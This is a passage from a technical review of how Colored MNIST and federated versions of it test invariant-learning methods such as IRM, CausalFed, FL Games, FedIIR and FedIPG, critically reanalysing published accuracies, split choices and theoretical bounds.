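| Waterbirds+ | 81.5 → 64.6 | 78.5 → 63.3 | 78.3 → 66.6 |
| CelebA | 88.1 → 63.1 | 88.0 → 59.3 | 89.3 → 60.2 |
| CelebA+ | 71.7 → 65.4 | 75.4 → 62.4 | 73.9 → 69.9 |

With noisy labels, IRM did worse than ERM on all four versions. V-REx did better than ERM on the two versions modeled on Colored MNIST, by 2.0 and 4.5 points, and worse on the other two. Qiao and Low reasonably conclude that there is no clear evidence of a general benefit. V-REx may still help on data whose environments differ in the same way as those in Colored MNIST, though the larger gain has wide error margins.

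They suggest several reasons for the weak transfer. Their networks were pretrained on a large collection of photographs, so they needed fewer training steps and had less time to memorize wrong labels. Gender in CelebA may be harder to recognize than blond hair, whereas color in Colored MNIST is much easier to recognize than a digit. The two environments in the plus versions also differ by less than two percentage points in the strength of the spurious correlation. For comparison, Colored MNIST environments with color-flip probabilities of 0.04 and 0.06 would need weights of 43 and −42 to reproduce the reversed test environment, instead of the original 8 and −7.

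Park and colleagues list worst-group accuracies for 20 methods on ColorMNIST, Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift, in which cats tend to appear indoors and dogs outdoors. The rank correlation between the methods' scores on ColorMNIST and their scores on the other datasets is about 0.83 for CelebA, 0.65 for Waterbirds and 0.54 for MetaShift, where 1 would mean an identical order of methods and 0 an unrelated one. These figures are rough because many of the scores on photographs come from earlier papers with somewhat different procedures.

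The toy task therefore does predict something when every dataset has known groups and the same metric. It is a poor guide to which of the successful methods is best. Seven methods score between 72.2% and 73.6% on ColorMNIST, but on CelebA the same seven range from 86.3% to 91.4%. There are also large exceptions:

- ElRep, which penalizes the size of a network's last-layer features, scores only 46.5% on ColorMNIST but ties for first place on CelebA with 91.4%. On MetaShift it comes last.
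- MMD scores 27.5% on ColorMNIST, less than ERM, and is second on MetaShift with 85.9%.
- PDE does well on ColorMNIST, Waterbirds and CelebA but falls below ERM on MetaShift. It also does so on MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which negation words are a misleading clue, with 65.8% against 66.8%.

In this comparison, IRM beats ERM by 5.4 points on Waterbirds but by only 0.4 on both CelebA and MetaShift. Nguyen and colleagues used four DomainBed datasets that have no marked spurious feature. When the methods use the same type of network and their settings are chosen on training sources, IRM is behind ERM on all four datasets, while Fishr is slightly ahead.

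| Test accuracy (%) | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 83.8 | 66.6 | 47.2 | 41.6 |
| IRM | 81.1 | 58.2 | 38.7 | 30.6 |
| Fishr | 85.5 | 68.6 | 47.4 | 41.7 |

The optimizer study by Vasudeva and colleagues also suggests that pretraining matters. On their colored digits, the optimizer Muon improved minority-group accuracy much earlier in training than two comparable optimizers. It had a similar advantage on rare classes when they trained a network from scratch on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. When they started from a network pretrained on other photographs, Adam did best on the rare classes and Muon came second.

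### A necessary check or a distraction

The best argument for keeping the toy task is that the right answer is known. If a method fails on natural photographs, the cause could be the objective, the optimizer, the environments or the lack of a learnable invariant feature. With colored digits, an experimenter can change one of these at a time and calculate what an ideal learner would do. If a method meant to ignore shortcuts by comparing environments fails on a single binary shortcut, there is little reason to trust it with many subtle ones.

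The task is therefore a necessary check for one specific ability, but not for usefulness in general. Mixup has a worst-group accuracy of 12.4% on ColorMNIST, but Qiao and Low found it the most consistent method on photographs from new sources with noisy labels. Rejecting every method that fails on colored digits would have ruled out both Mixup and ElRep.

One objection to the task is that it rewards work on a problem that may be uncommon. It combines a trivially easy shortcut, an invariant feature that predicts less well, and environments that reveal the difference. Qiao and Low suspect that this failure of ERM is less pronounced in practice, though they add that certain adversarial attacks could create similar conditions. Other changes, such as using a newer network, may also matter more than the training objective. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, replacing ERM's network with a more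 modern one raised its average over the four photographic benchmarks by 2.1 points, while replacing ERM with Fishr on the older network raised it by 1.0. But the newer network lowered ERM's accuracy from 47.2% to 42.0% on TerraIncognita, where the test images come from wildlife cameras in new places.

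## The first federated versions, 2021–2022

Colored MNIST becomes a federated task with almost no change. The 80% and 90% environments each become one client, and the server tests the shared model on the reversed environment, which no client trains on. FedAvg should fail here as ERM does, since the two have the same objective.

This arrangement gives the learner the environment label for every image, but no participant has access to images from both environments. Comparing the environments to find that color is unreliable therefore depends on the information clients exchange. The first federated versions differ mainly in what clients exchange and how often.

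### IRMv1 with one step per round

The IRMv1 objective is a sum with one term per environment, so it can be split across clients. Client $k$ can use its own images to compute its term $L_k$, which is its risk $R^k$ plus the weighted penalty, and the gradient of $L_k$. *Exploiting Personalized Invariance for Better Out-of-distribution Generalization in Federated Learning* (Tang, Guo and Zhang, 2022) uses this split to run IRM without moving the data.

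Suppose that $K$ clients of equal size each take one full-batch step from the shared parameters $\theta_t$, and the server averages the results:

$$\frac1K\sum_{k}\big(\theta_t-\eta\nabla L_k(\theta_t)\big)=\theta_t-\frac{\eta}{K}\,\nabla\sum_k L_k(\theta_t).$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary gradient step on the whole IRMv1 objective. Federated training therefore follows exactly the same path as central training and inherits its successes and problems. (The 2019 experiment used Adam, so to reproduce it the server would have to apply Adam to the averaged gradient.)

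The drawback is the amount of communication, since the 2019 schedule's 501 steps would take 501 rounds. McMahan and colleagues designed FedAvg to reduce the number of rounds by having each client take many steps before reporting back, but IRMv1 doesn't combine well with multiple local steps.

### IRMv1 with many local steps

Where the plain risk $R^k$ is lowest, no small change to the predictor lowers it, including rescaling its output, so the penalty is zero there. A client that trains on $L_k$ until it can improve no further therefore reaches the same minimizer as it would without the penalty. Hao, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant Federated Learning for Edge Intelligence*, prove this for a similar penalty and a convex loss. Their penalty squares the inner product of the parameters and the gradient. For a linear model, this is the same as IRMv1's penalty, because scaling all the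 parameters scales the output. Their algorithm takes only one local step per round, so it avoids the problem that follows.

The penalty therefore moves the minimum of the sum without moving the minimum of any individual term. For example, in the two-bit version of the task, with weights in log-odds, color determines the prediction whenever its weight is larger than shape's.

| Training | Weight on shape | Weight on color | Expected test accuracy |
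|---|---|---|---|
| 80% client alone | 1.10 | 1.39 | 10% |
| 90% client alone | 1.10 | 2.20 | 10% |
| Average of the two clients | 1.10 | 1.79 | 10% |
| ERM on the pooled data | 1.10 | 1.73 | 10% |
| IRMv1, both penalties at the same parameters | 1.10 | 0 | 75% |

Each client satisfies its own penalty by calibrating the model's use of color to its own data. The averaged model relies on color slightly more than an ERM model does, and in the next round both clients return to their previous local solutions.

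Starting from the shape rule, the correct answer, doesn't help either. Each client can lower its loss by giving color some weight, and if it also raises the weight on shape, its own penalty stays at zero. Both clients move in the same direction, so averaging doesn't cancel the change. Central IRMv1 avoids this only because it evaluates both penalties at the same parameters.

This is the extreme case, and a client that takes five or ten steps per round will end up somewhere between the last row and the row for the average. Averaging the parameters of a deep network also differs from averaging its outputs. But the experimental results are still consistent with this analysis. In *Mitigating Data Heterogeneity in Federated Learning with Data Augmentation* (2022), a federated version of IRM scored 91.1% on unseen rotations of MNIST digits with one local step per round, and 11% with the standard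 200. Guessing among ten digits gives about 10%, so training seems to have collapsed. The digits had no misleading color, so the result confirms that many local steps can ruin IRM but does not show that they do so through calibration.

*Benchmarking Algorithms for Federated Domain Generalization* (2023) covers IRM and five other methods, each run separately inside every client with ordinary averaging at the server. According to the paper, all of them reduce to the plain federated baseline if a client has data from only one domain. This is true of methods that compare domains inside a client, since there is nothing to compare. IRMv1, however, still has a penalty with one domain. Its local minimizer is the same as the baseline's, but a run with one step per round is not.

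Tang and colleagues tested distributed IRM on colored digits with four clients. Color matched the label on 95%, 90%, 85% and 80% of the clients' training images, and each client's digits had a different rotation. When color matched the label on 10% of test images, FedAvg scored 20.8% and IRM 51.5%. IRM's accuracy stayed between 51.2% and 52.2% as this share rose from 10% to 50%, so color hardly affected it. Shape can't have contributed much either, because 51.5% is close to guessing and a model that classified the digits well by shape would score nearly 75%.

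They also let each client fine-tune the IRM model on its own data, a common way of adapting a shared model to individual clients. Accuracy on the reversed colors fell from 51.5% to 21.4%. The fine-tuning minimized the plain loss, without the IRMv1 penalty. By the argument above, adding the penalty would not have changed what each client was training toward, because each client had only one environment.

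### CausalFed

One way around the problem is to let the server compute the penalties. Francis, Tenison and Rish (2021) proposed this approach, called CausalFed, in *Towards Causal Federated Learning for Enhanced Robustness and Privacy*. A round goes roughly as follows.

1. Each client runs its images through its copy of the network, which turns every image into a vector of features.
2. The client sends these vectors and the corresponding labels to the server.
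3. The server computes each client's loss and IRM penalty and adds them up.
4. The clients update their networks using the gradient of that total.

The server can therefore use both clients' penalties in a single update. For Colored MNIST, Francis and colleagues gave each of two clients 2,000 images and kept another 2,000 at the server for the reversed test. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network.

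| Method | Training (%) | Test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 80.3 | 11.0 |
| Fed-ERM (CausalFed without a penalty) | 83.0 | 10.2 |
| CausalFed with IRM | 59.3 | 60.3 |
| CausalFed with random matching | 60.4 | 65.6 |
| CausalFedGSD with IRM | 55.3 | 52.3 |
| CausalFedGSD with random matching | 57.4 | 55.6 |

Fed-ERM, the control, exchanges the same features and labels but does no better than FedAvg, so the improvement comes from the penalty.

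The IRM version has almost the same accuracy in training and at test, as expected of a model that ignores color, but it isn't a very good model. If the labels had the usual 25% noise, 60% accuracy means the network got the digit's class wrong about 30% of the time. Francis and colleagues don't mention label noise when they describe the dataset, so the highest accuracy possible without using color could be 75% or 100%. They also don't report the variation between runs, and with 2,000 test images the standard error from sampling alone is about 1.1 percentage points.

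Random matching replaces the IRM penalty with a penalty on the distance between the feature vectors of randomly paired images, one from each client. It had the best test score, 65.6%, which is hard to explain if the labels were noisy, as in the 2019 task. In that case, if the paired images have the same label, their colors differ in $0.8\times0.1+0.2\times0.9=26\%$ of pairs, and their shapes point to different classes in $2\times0.75\times0.25=37.5\%$. Matching would then penalize shape more than color. If the pairing ignores labels, both differ half the time and neither has an advantage. With clean labels and same-label pairs, shape would always agree, and matching would favor it. So either the labels were cleaner than in the 2019 task, or something other than the matching penalty produced the score.

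### What CausalFed gives away

Unlike FedAvg, CausalFed sends the server every label and a feature vector for every image. Early in training, before the network has learned to discard anything, this vector may contain much of the image. Francis and colleagues acknowledge that sharing these representations raises privacy concerns.

They also argue that CausalFed improves privacy by protecting against membership inference, an attack that tries to tell whether a given image was in the training set. On Colored MNIST, the attack was right 79.2% of the time against FedAvg and 56.9% against CausalFed with IRM. They attribute the difference to causal features, which they say help the model generalize better and so reveal less about individual training examples. That may be part of the reason, but the model also gets only 59% of its training images right, so it hasn't memorized much that an attacker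 could detect. The attack also doesn't measure what the server could learn from the features and labels it receives, which is the more obvious risk.

Their alternative, CausalFedGSD, avoids sending features. Before training, the server gives every client a small shared dataset drawn from several environments. Each client then runs IRM locally, with its own images as one environment and the shared images as another, and returns only its parameters for averaging. In principle, this also fixes the problem with local training, because a client with two environments can no longer satisfy both penalties by calibrating color to its own data. However, the method scored a disappointing 52.3% with IRM and 55.6% with matching.

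The shared data also needs a source. A server that already has labeled images from several environments could run IRM on them without any clients, although with fewer images. If the shared images included reversed colors, the test environment would no longer be new to the model.

### Gradients that agree in sign

In the same month, the same three researchers tried another approach in *Gradient-Masked Federated Optimization* (Tenison, Francis and Rish, 2021). They argue that FedAvg combines the clients' separate optima instead of finding one they share. They illustrate this with two clients and a two-parameter model. Each client's loss is lowest at a different point, where the other client's loss is high. Both clients also have a shallower minimum at the same third point, which would be the better choice for a new client, but the average of the two losses is lower at the separate minima.

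In FedGMA, clients return their gradients as well as their parameters. The server sets a component of the gradient to zero unless it has the same sign in a large majority of the clients' gradients. It then averages the parameters as FedAvg does and takes an extra step along the masked gradient.

FedGMA generalized better than FedAvg on colored digits with color-flip probabilities between 0.1 and 0.2 in training and reversed colors at test. The advantage was clearest when each client had images of only two digits.

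However, the mask is poorly suited to this shortcut because it tests only the signs of the gradients, while the clients differ in how much they should rely on color. Color helps both clients of the original task, so their gradients agree in sign until color's weight reaches 1.39, the best value for the 80% client. The mask blocks further growth only at that point, when color's weight already exceeds shape's 1.10. The clearer gain with two-digit clients may therefore come more from the uneven split of digits than from color.

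### FL Games

Gupta and colleagues started from *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, in which each environment has its own classifier and the model predicts with their average. This makes it easy to treat each environment as a client. They changed the original procedure to address three drawbacks for federated use.

In the original game, the environments take turns updating, so with ten clients the last one waits for the other nine. In FL Games, all clients update in parallel, each using the most recent classifiers it has from the others.

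**Memory.** To dampen the original game's swings in accuracy, each FL Games client trains against the others' past classifiers as well as their current ones. With two clients, client $k$ chooses $w_k$ to minimize its loss when the prediction is

$$\tfrac12\Big(w_k+w_q+\frac{1}{|B_q|}\sum_{j}w_q^{(j)}\Big),$$

where $B_q$ holds the last few classifiers of the other client, $q$. In the experiments it held five. With this memory, training accuracy swung about once every 50 rounds instead of at every step. (The formula divides three terms by two, so it isn't quite an average. The model that makes the final predictions uses only the current classifiers and is a true average.)

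In the variable version, the clients also train a shared representation. Each client computes the representation's gradient over all of its images instead of a small batch, so that each round of communication makes more progress. On Colored Fashion MNIST, the three changes together reduced the average number of rounds from 455 to 128, according to the later workshop version by Gupta and colleagues.

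In FL Games, images and labels stay on the clients, and rounds alternate between training the representation and training the classifiers. In representation rounds, the clients send gradients to the server, which averages them in proportion to the number of images. In classifier rounds, every client updates its own classifier and receives copies of all the others. FL Games therefore reveals more about each client to the rest than FedAvg does, because FedAvg clients see only the average. For instance, the two clients' classifiers can develop color weights of opposite sign, from which each client could infer something about the other's data. Gupta and colleagues call their variants privacy-preserving, but they don't test what the classifiers reveal.

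### Test accuracy above training accuracy

Gupta and colleagues used two training clients and ran every method five times. FedAvg's accuracy was 84.5% in training and 12.5% in testing, close to the 85% and 10% expected from predicting by color alone. The best variant, a parallel game with a variable representation and no memory, reached 68.3% in testing. They conclude from the high test scores that none of their variants relies on the spurious correlation.

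The training scores suggest otherwise. That best variant was right on only 52.9% of its training images, and a model that ignores color should do about equally well on both. By the identity with weights 8 and −7, the expected test accuracy of a fixed rule is

$$A(0.9)=\bar A+7.5\,\big[A(0.2)-A(0.1)\big],$$

where $\bar A$ is its average accuracy on the two training clients. To get from 52.9% to 68.3%, the model must be about two points more accurate on the 80% client than on the 90% client. As with the best Fishr score, this suggests that the model uses color in reverse. Following reversed color on about a fifth of the images, and a mediocre reading of shape on the rest, would produce both scores.

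Accuracy changes linearly with the color-flip probability, so the two published scores give an estimate of each model's accuracy when color carries no information ($p_e=0.5$). The last column shows this estimate.

| Method | Training (%) | Test (%) | Estimate with uninformative color (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 84.5 | 12.5 | 50.9 |
| Taking turns, fixed representation | 55.8 | 66.6 | 60.8 |
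| Taking turns, fixed, memory | 62.8 | 66.8 | 64.7 |
| Taking turns, variable | 56.4 | 63.8 | 59.8 |
| Taking turns, variable, memory and full gradients | 61.0 | 65.8 | 63.3 |
| Parallel, fixed | 58.0 | 67.1 | 62.3 |
| Parallel, fixed, memory | 61.1 | 67.2 | 63.9 |
| Parallel, variable | 52.9 | 68.3 | 60.1 |
| Parallel, variable, memory and full gradients | 63.1 | 65.7 | 64.3 |

All eight games have higher accuracy at test than in training. The game with the highest test accuracy ranks second to last in the final column. The four variants with memory have gaps of 2.6 to 6.1 points, compared with 7.4 to 15.5 for the four without, so memory seems to help more than the test scores alone would indicate.

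This is an inference from averages, and the runs varied a lot. For the best variant, the standard deviation was 8.0 points in training and 5.2 at test. With five runs, the standard error of the 15.5-point gap is roughly 4 to 6 points, depending on how the two scores vary together. Chance therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but the estimate of one fifth is rough. The training scores come from images the model has trained on, but memorizing their labels would only have made the gap smaller.

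The stopping rule is a likely cause. Gupta and colleagues keep the original game's rule of stopping at low training accuracy. As the average classifier shifts from using color toward using it in reverse, its training accuracy keeps falling and its test accuracy keeps rising. The rule can therefore select a model that uses color in reverse instead of ignoring it, and such a model does well on the test because the correlation between color and label is reversed there.

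The results on other datasets are mixed. On Colored Fashion MNIST, the game with turns, a fixed representation and memory scored 75.2% in training and 71.8% at test. These scores look much more like those of a model that has learned shape. On a version of CIFAR-10 in which the position of a small black patch replaces color, the best test score in the first version of the paper was 52.1%, which is 39 points above FedAvg but hardly better than guessing. In the workshop version, the best variant on a dataset of colored geometric shapes scored 54.3% in training and 68.9% at test. The higher test score again suggests reversed color.

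The workshop version also adds two federated baselines to the Colored MNIST comparison. FedProx, which penalizes clients for moving far from the server's parameters, scored 29.3% at test, and FedBN, which keeps normalization layers local to each client, scored 47.2%. Both matched the labels of more than 99% of their training images, so they had memorized wrong labels. By the earlier estimate, such memorization alone can raise accuracy on reversed colors to about 33%. FedProx's lead over FedAvg may therefore come from memorization rather than from relying less on color, and so may part of FedBN's lead.

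### From two clients to ten

Gupta and colleagues also divided the training data among 2, 3, 5 and 10 clients, with color-flip probabilities spaced evenly from 0.1 to 0.3. On average, color matched the label 80% of the time, more often than shape did. The number of rounds needed rose sharply with the number of clients when they took turns updating, but not when they updated in parallel. Parallel updates also gave similar or higher test accuracy.

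The measure called "rounds to equilibrium" is best read as the number of rounds until the stopping rule takes effect, because the game with a fixed representation has no equilibrium on this task.

More clients don't necessarily make the task harder. The most different clients are now 0.2 apart instead of 0.1, so the weights needed to reach the reversed environment shrink from 8 and −7 to 4 and −3. As in Choe and colleagues' experiments, the clients in between add nothing new. Learning does get harder with less data, though, and ten clients sharing 60,000 images have about 6,000 each. On the colored geometric shapes, parallel training scored 57.3% with two clients and 59.4% with ten, a difference well within the spread between runs.

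They also report tests with five and ten classes, where each class has its own color and the test images take the color of the next class. The ten-class scores listed for Colored MNIST are about 69%, whether clients take turns or update in parallel. However, the two-class rows in the same table are identical to the main results for Colored Fashion MNIST, so at least part of the table seems to be labeled with the wrong dataset, and the ten-class scores may not be for Colored MNIST.

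Finally, Gupta and colleagues varied how much each client trains between exchanges, and test accuracy fell as the number of local steps increased. When each client used all of its data in every update, training stopped oscillating but settled at a lower test accuracy than the standard version. FL Games has no penalty that a client could satisfy on its own, but its trade-off is similar to IRMv1's. The more thoroughly a client adapts to its own data before the next exchange, the more its classifier reflects how reliably color predicts the label in that client's data.

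## Larger and more varied client populations, 2022–2026

Two clients that take part in every round are enough to test an idea, but a real federation may contain thousands of phones, with only a few online at a time. Later experiments therefore use five to 500 clients. The experimenter must decide how many images each client gets and how often the color doesn't match the label in those images. These choices can affect the score more than the learning method does, because color is still the best predictor of the label in the training data under some splits but not others.

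### Choices in a federated split

With 50,000 training images, ten clients get 5,000 each and 500 clients get 100 each. Smaller clients make it harder to detect that color is unreliable. Suppose that the color-flip probability $p_e$ ranges evenly from 0.1 to 0.2 and that 25% of the labels are wrong. Across ten clients, the share of images whose color matches the label has a standard deviation of about 3.2 points. The share whose shape matches the label has a standard deviation of only 0.6 points, all due to chance. Across 500 clients, the standard deviations are 4.6 points for color and 4.3 for shape. Shape then looks almost as unstable as color, so a method that penalizes differences between clients can hardly distinguish the two.

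The mix of digits on each client also matters. Many federated experiments copy the hardest split of McMahan and colleagues, in which most clients see only two digits. If each client gets two different digits at random, four clients in nine get both from the same half of the range, such as 1 and 3. All of such a client's images have the same preliminary label and the label errors are random, so only color, not shape, can help predict the label.

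The server may also contact only some of the clients in each round, so the average it computes depends on which clients are available.

Finally, the test can use clients that took no part in training, or new data collected from the training clients under different conditions. An unseen client can still be easy for a model that predicts from color alone. If the client has $p_e=0.15$, the model will be right on 85% of its images.

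### Three ten-client examples

In this hypothetical setup, ten clients each hold 5,000 images with the usual 25% label noise, and the test environment has $p_e=0.9$. The table shows how the best predictor on the pooled data would behave. FedAvg is meant to find this predictor, which follows color when the average $p_e$ is below 0.25.

| Color-flip probabilities | Average | Weight on color (shape's is 1.10) | Expected test accuracy |
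|---|---|---|---|
| All ten at 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.73 | 10% |
| Evenly spaced from 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.15 | 1.73 | 10% |
| Nine at 0.15, one at 0.9 | 0.225 | 1.24 | 10% |
| Eight at 0.15, two at 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 75% |

If every client has $p_e=0.15$, the ten clients are ten random samples from one environment. The same combination of shape and color is best on all of them, so it satisfies IRM's constraint and has no IRMv1 or V-REx penalty. Color is an invariant feature of these training data, and comparing clients cannot show that it will fail later.

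When the ten clients have probabilities evenly spaced from 0.1 to 0.2, FedAvg has the same target as before, but color predicts the label better on some clients than on others. The task is as hard for FedAvg as the original and still solvable in principle. However, the evidence against color is weaker than if five clients had 0.1 and five had 0.2. If we estimate a fixed rule's accuracy at $p_e=0.9$ by fitting a straight line to its accuracies on the ten clients, the standard error is about 1.6 times as large with even spacing as with the two groups.

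If two of ten clients have reversed colors, plain FedAvg can do well on them without any method for finding invariant features. One such client is too few unless it holds more than 13.3% of the images, because FedAvg weights clients by their number of images. In either case, a high score is weak evidence for a new method, and the test colors are no longer new to the federation.

Partial participation complicates this last case. If the server picks three of the ten clients at random, about 47% of rounds include neither of the two reversed clients. In those rounds, every active client trains the model to rely on color, and the effect is stronger if clients take many local steps.

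### Masking updates by sign

Tenison, Sreeramadas and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Masked Averaging for Federated Learning*, developed the sign-based mask of FedGMA further. Clients send the same parameter updates as in FedAvg. For each parameter $j$, the server computes how far the $N$ active clients agree on the direction of change:

$$A_j=\Big|\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\operatorname{sign}(\Delta_j^n)\Big| .$$

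If $A_j$ is at least a threshold $\tau$, the server applies the average update in full. Otherwise it multiplies the update by $A_j$. The experiments use $\tau=0.4$. With ten active clients, a seven-to-three majority passes, a six-to-four majority shrinks the update to a fifth, and a tie blocks it. (The paper describes this threshold as 60% of the clients agreeing, but the formula requires 70%.)

Like FedGMA's mask, this mask would do little to reduce the model's reliance on color. In the two-bit version of the narrow spread, color's weight grows freely to 1.61 and stops at 1.69, slightly below FedAvg's 1.73 and well above shape's 1.10. With two reversed clients, eight of the ten clients favor color at the start, which is enough to pass the threshold.

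Tenison and colleagues tested the mask on FedCMNIST, a ten-digit task in which each client has its own link between colors and digits. The test set's link differs from every training client's. They used 10, 100 or 500 clients, with ten active per round, and in some runs they also limited each client to two digits. The table gives test accuracy with FedAvg as the base algorithm.

| Clients | No digit skew: plain (%) | No digit skew: masked (%) | Two digits per client: plain (%) | Two digits per client: masked (%) |
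|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.4 | 90.4 | 86.8 | 89.2 |
| 100 | 89.9 | 91.4 | 85.6 | 88.3 |
| 500 | 89.0 | 90.1 | 84.5 | 86.2 |

Across three other base algorithms, masking gave the higher average in all 24 comparisons. The mean gain was 2.7 points when clients had only two digits and 0.8 points otherwise. Masking therefore seems to help more with missing digits than with misleading colors.

Plain FedAvg scores above 84% on FedCMNIST, which rules out 25% label noise in the test set and suggests that color had a limited effect on accuracy. This makes sense if the clients share a palette but link colors to digits differently, because the links then largely cancel out in the pooled data. FedCMNIST is closer to the example with reversed clients than to the 2019 task.

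In a separate experiment on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, Tenison and colleagues compared a single round with and without the mask and found that its effect depended on how many clients were active. With five of ten clients active, masking raised accuracy on the inactive clients from 75.1% to 78.5% and also improved it on the active ones. With two active, it raised accuracy on the inactive clients from 71.6% to 75.8% but lowered it on the active ones from 89.6% to 86.7%. Two clients can only agree or tie, so the soft mask becomes all-or-nothing and blocks many updates.

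### Gradient variances and geometric means

*FedILC* (Zhu, Ezzine and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that uses the size of the gradients as well as their signs. Each client sends the server its average gradient and the variance of its gradients across images. As in Fishr, a penalty discourages differences between the clients' variances. In the published pseudocode, the server computes the gradient of this penalty. The variances alone don't contain enough information for that, so the clients would have to help.

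The server also replaces the ordinary average of the gradients with a weighted geometric mean. For one parameter, let $E^+$ of the $E$ clients have positive gradients and $E^-$ have negative ones. The combined gradient is

$$\frac{E^+}{E}\Big(\prod_{e:\,G_e>0}|G_e|\Big)^{1/E^+}-\frac{E^-}{E}\Big(\prod_{e:\,G_e<0}|G_e|\Big)^{1/E^-}.$$

A geometric mean is small if any of its members is small, so a direction that matters to only a few clients has less influence. For gradients of 4 and 1, the geometric mean is 2, while the ordinary mean is 2.5. But the formula treats positive and negative gradients separately, so for gradients of 4 and −1 each group has only one member, and the result is 1.5, the same as the ordinary mean. With two clients, using the geometric mean therefore makes no difference when their gradients disagree in sign, which is when a difference would be most useful.

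Zhu and colleagues tested on Colored MNIST with five clients, whose color-flip probabilities were 15%, 30%, 45%, 60% and 75%. The test set had a color-flip probability of 90% and 15% label noise. The training average is 45%, so color barely predicts the label in the pooled data. If the training labels are as noisy as the test labels, the best pooled predictor gives shape a weight of 1.73 and color a weight of 0.20. The test environment is also much closer to the training environments than in the original task. Expressing its flip probability as a weighted sum of those of the two most extreme clients takes weights of 1.25 and −0.25, compared with 8 and −7 in the original task.

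The FedSGD baseline, in which each client computes one gradient per round and the server averages them, scored 78.1%. As expected, this was not far below the 85% that a perfect shape rule would reach. The best version of FedILC, which takes the geometric mean across clients, scored 79.0%. The geometric mean without the variance penalty scored 78.1%, the same as the baseline.

Another version, which takes the geometric mean across small batches within each client, scored 77.9%. Batches from one client all have the same color-flip probability, so comparing them can't reveal that color is unreliable. Zhu and colleagues designed this version for clients with mixed data, such as a hospital with several patient groups. It did better on rotated photographs, where each client had images at three different angles.

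All these accuracies come from the point in training with the lowest test loss. A 0.9-point lead measured this way, on a split where averaging already favors shape, is weak evidence about whether FedILC could solve the original task.

### Aligning the classifier's gradients

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Federated Learning via Implicit Invariant Relationships* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduces FedIIR, a method in which clients compare gradients before they train. This group is different from the one that made Colored MNIST Plus. FedIIR resembles IGA but aligns only the gradients of the classifier, the last layer or layers of the network. One round works as follows.

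1. The server sends the current model to a random subset of clients.
2. Each client computes the gradient of its loss with respect to the classifier, using all its images.
3. The server averages these gradients. To reduce noise when few clients are active, it blends the result with averages from earlier rounds.
4. Each client takes many local steps on its ordinary loss plus $\frac{\gamma}{2}\|g_c-\bar g\|^2$, where $g_c$ is its current classifier gradient and $\bar g$ is the average from step 3, which stays fixed during the round.
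5. The server averages the clients' parameter updates, as in FedAvg.

Unlike IRMv1's penalty, this penalty usually remains when a client minimizes its own loss, because the client's gradient is then zero but the average gradient usually isn't. If training reaches a point where the average gradient is zero and all the clients' gradients are equal, each client's gradient must be zero. No small change to the classifier then helps any client, much as IRM requires.

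Guo and colleagues also ask which unseen clients the model should work for. They consider every distribution that is an affine combination of the training clients' distributions:

$$P_\lambda=\sum_c\lambda_cP_c,\qquad \sum_c\lambda_c=1,\qquad \lambda_c\ge-\nu .$$

This condition allows negative weights, so it covers the reversed environment of Colored MNIST, $P_{0.9}=8P_{0.2}-7P_{0.1}$, with $\nu=7$. If it allowed only mixtures with nonnegative weights, it would cover environments only up to $p_e=0.2$.

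Being covered is not the same as being protected, however. The theorem bounds the loss on the unseen client by the average training loss plus a multiple of two other terms. One measures how much the clients' best classifiers disagree, and the other measures how much the distributions of their images differ. If the loss counts errors, the multiple is $1+2\times7=15$ for two clients. A perfect shape rule has a training error of 0.25 and no disagreement between classifiers. The image distributions differ by 0.05, because shape and color point to the same label on 65% of images in one environment and 70% in the other. The bound on the test error is therefore

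$$0.25+15\times(0+0.05)=1.00 .$$

The actual error is 0.25, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee here, even for the right answer. The multiple is also 15 for ten clients spaced evenly from 0.1 to 0.2, so adding clients within the same range doesn't improve the bound.

Guo and colleagues tested FedIIR on rotated MNIST digits and three collections of photographs and artwork (VLCS, PACS and OfficeHome), but not on Colored MNIST. With one client per training source, FedIIR averaged 81.1% accuracy on unseen sources and FedAvg 80.6%. With 50 clients, three to five of them active per round, the averages fell to 77.0% and 71.3%.

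The larger gap probably has more to do with training speed than with invariance. The 50 clients come from splitting the same sources at random, so they add no new environments. But with only three of the 50 active per round, each client trains about six times in 100 rounds, compared with 100 times when there are only three clients. FedAvg's drop from 80.6% to 71.3% suggests that it had not finished learning, and FedIIR converged faster in the accuracy curves.

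The penalty weights are also far too small for Colored MNIST, at least in the two-bit version. FedIIR beat FedAvg with $\gamma$ between 0.0001 and 0.01 but did worse than FedAvg at 0.1. The best pooled predictor's training loss is 0.208 lower than the shape rule's, and its mean squared gradient difference is only 0.0021, so $\gamma$ would have to be about 200 for the penalty to outweigh the lower loss. A smaller $\gamma$ might be enough in a network with larger feature values, because the gradients would be larger, but the published settings give no reason to expect that FedIIR would reject color.

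### A local penalty and ten colors

FedIPG, the method of Hao and colleagues, needs no extra exchange. Each client minimizes

$$f_i(w)=R_i(w)+\lambda\,\langle\nabla R_i(w),w\rangle^2 .$$

The idea is to split each client's best parameters into two perpendicular parts, one shared by all clients and one specific to that client. At the shared solution, a client's gradient should point only along its specific part, so its inner product with the shared parameters should be zero. The penalty pushes this inner product toward zero.

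FedIPG is closer to IRMv1 than this derivation suggests, and not only for linear models. In a ReLU network with $L$ layers and no bias terms, multiplying all the parameters by a positive $c$ multiplies the output by $c^L$, so the FedIPG penalty is $L^2$ times the IRMv1 penalty. For such a network, FedIPG with one local step per round is distributed IRMv1 with a rescaled penalty, and it should succeed and fail on the same problems.

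Hao and colleagues combine the penalty with an exit strategy. Clients with slow connections or very unusual data leave the training but still use the finished model, so it has to work on data it was not trained on. In tests with 50 clients, FedIPG did slightly better than FedIIR on unseen sources: 95.7% against 94.2% on rotated digits, and 69.3% against 68.4% on PACS.

They also built a ten-color version of Colored MNIST with ten combinations of colors and digits. Each run divides nine combinations among 50 clients and keeps the tenth for testing. Each combination presumably assigns a color to every digit, because holding out a single pair such as "red 3" would remove the digit 3 from training. Averaged over the ten test combinations, FedIPG was about 5% more accurate than traditional federated methods and 2% more accurate than FedIIR. FedIPG had the highest accuracy on five of the ten.

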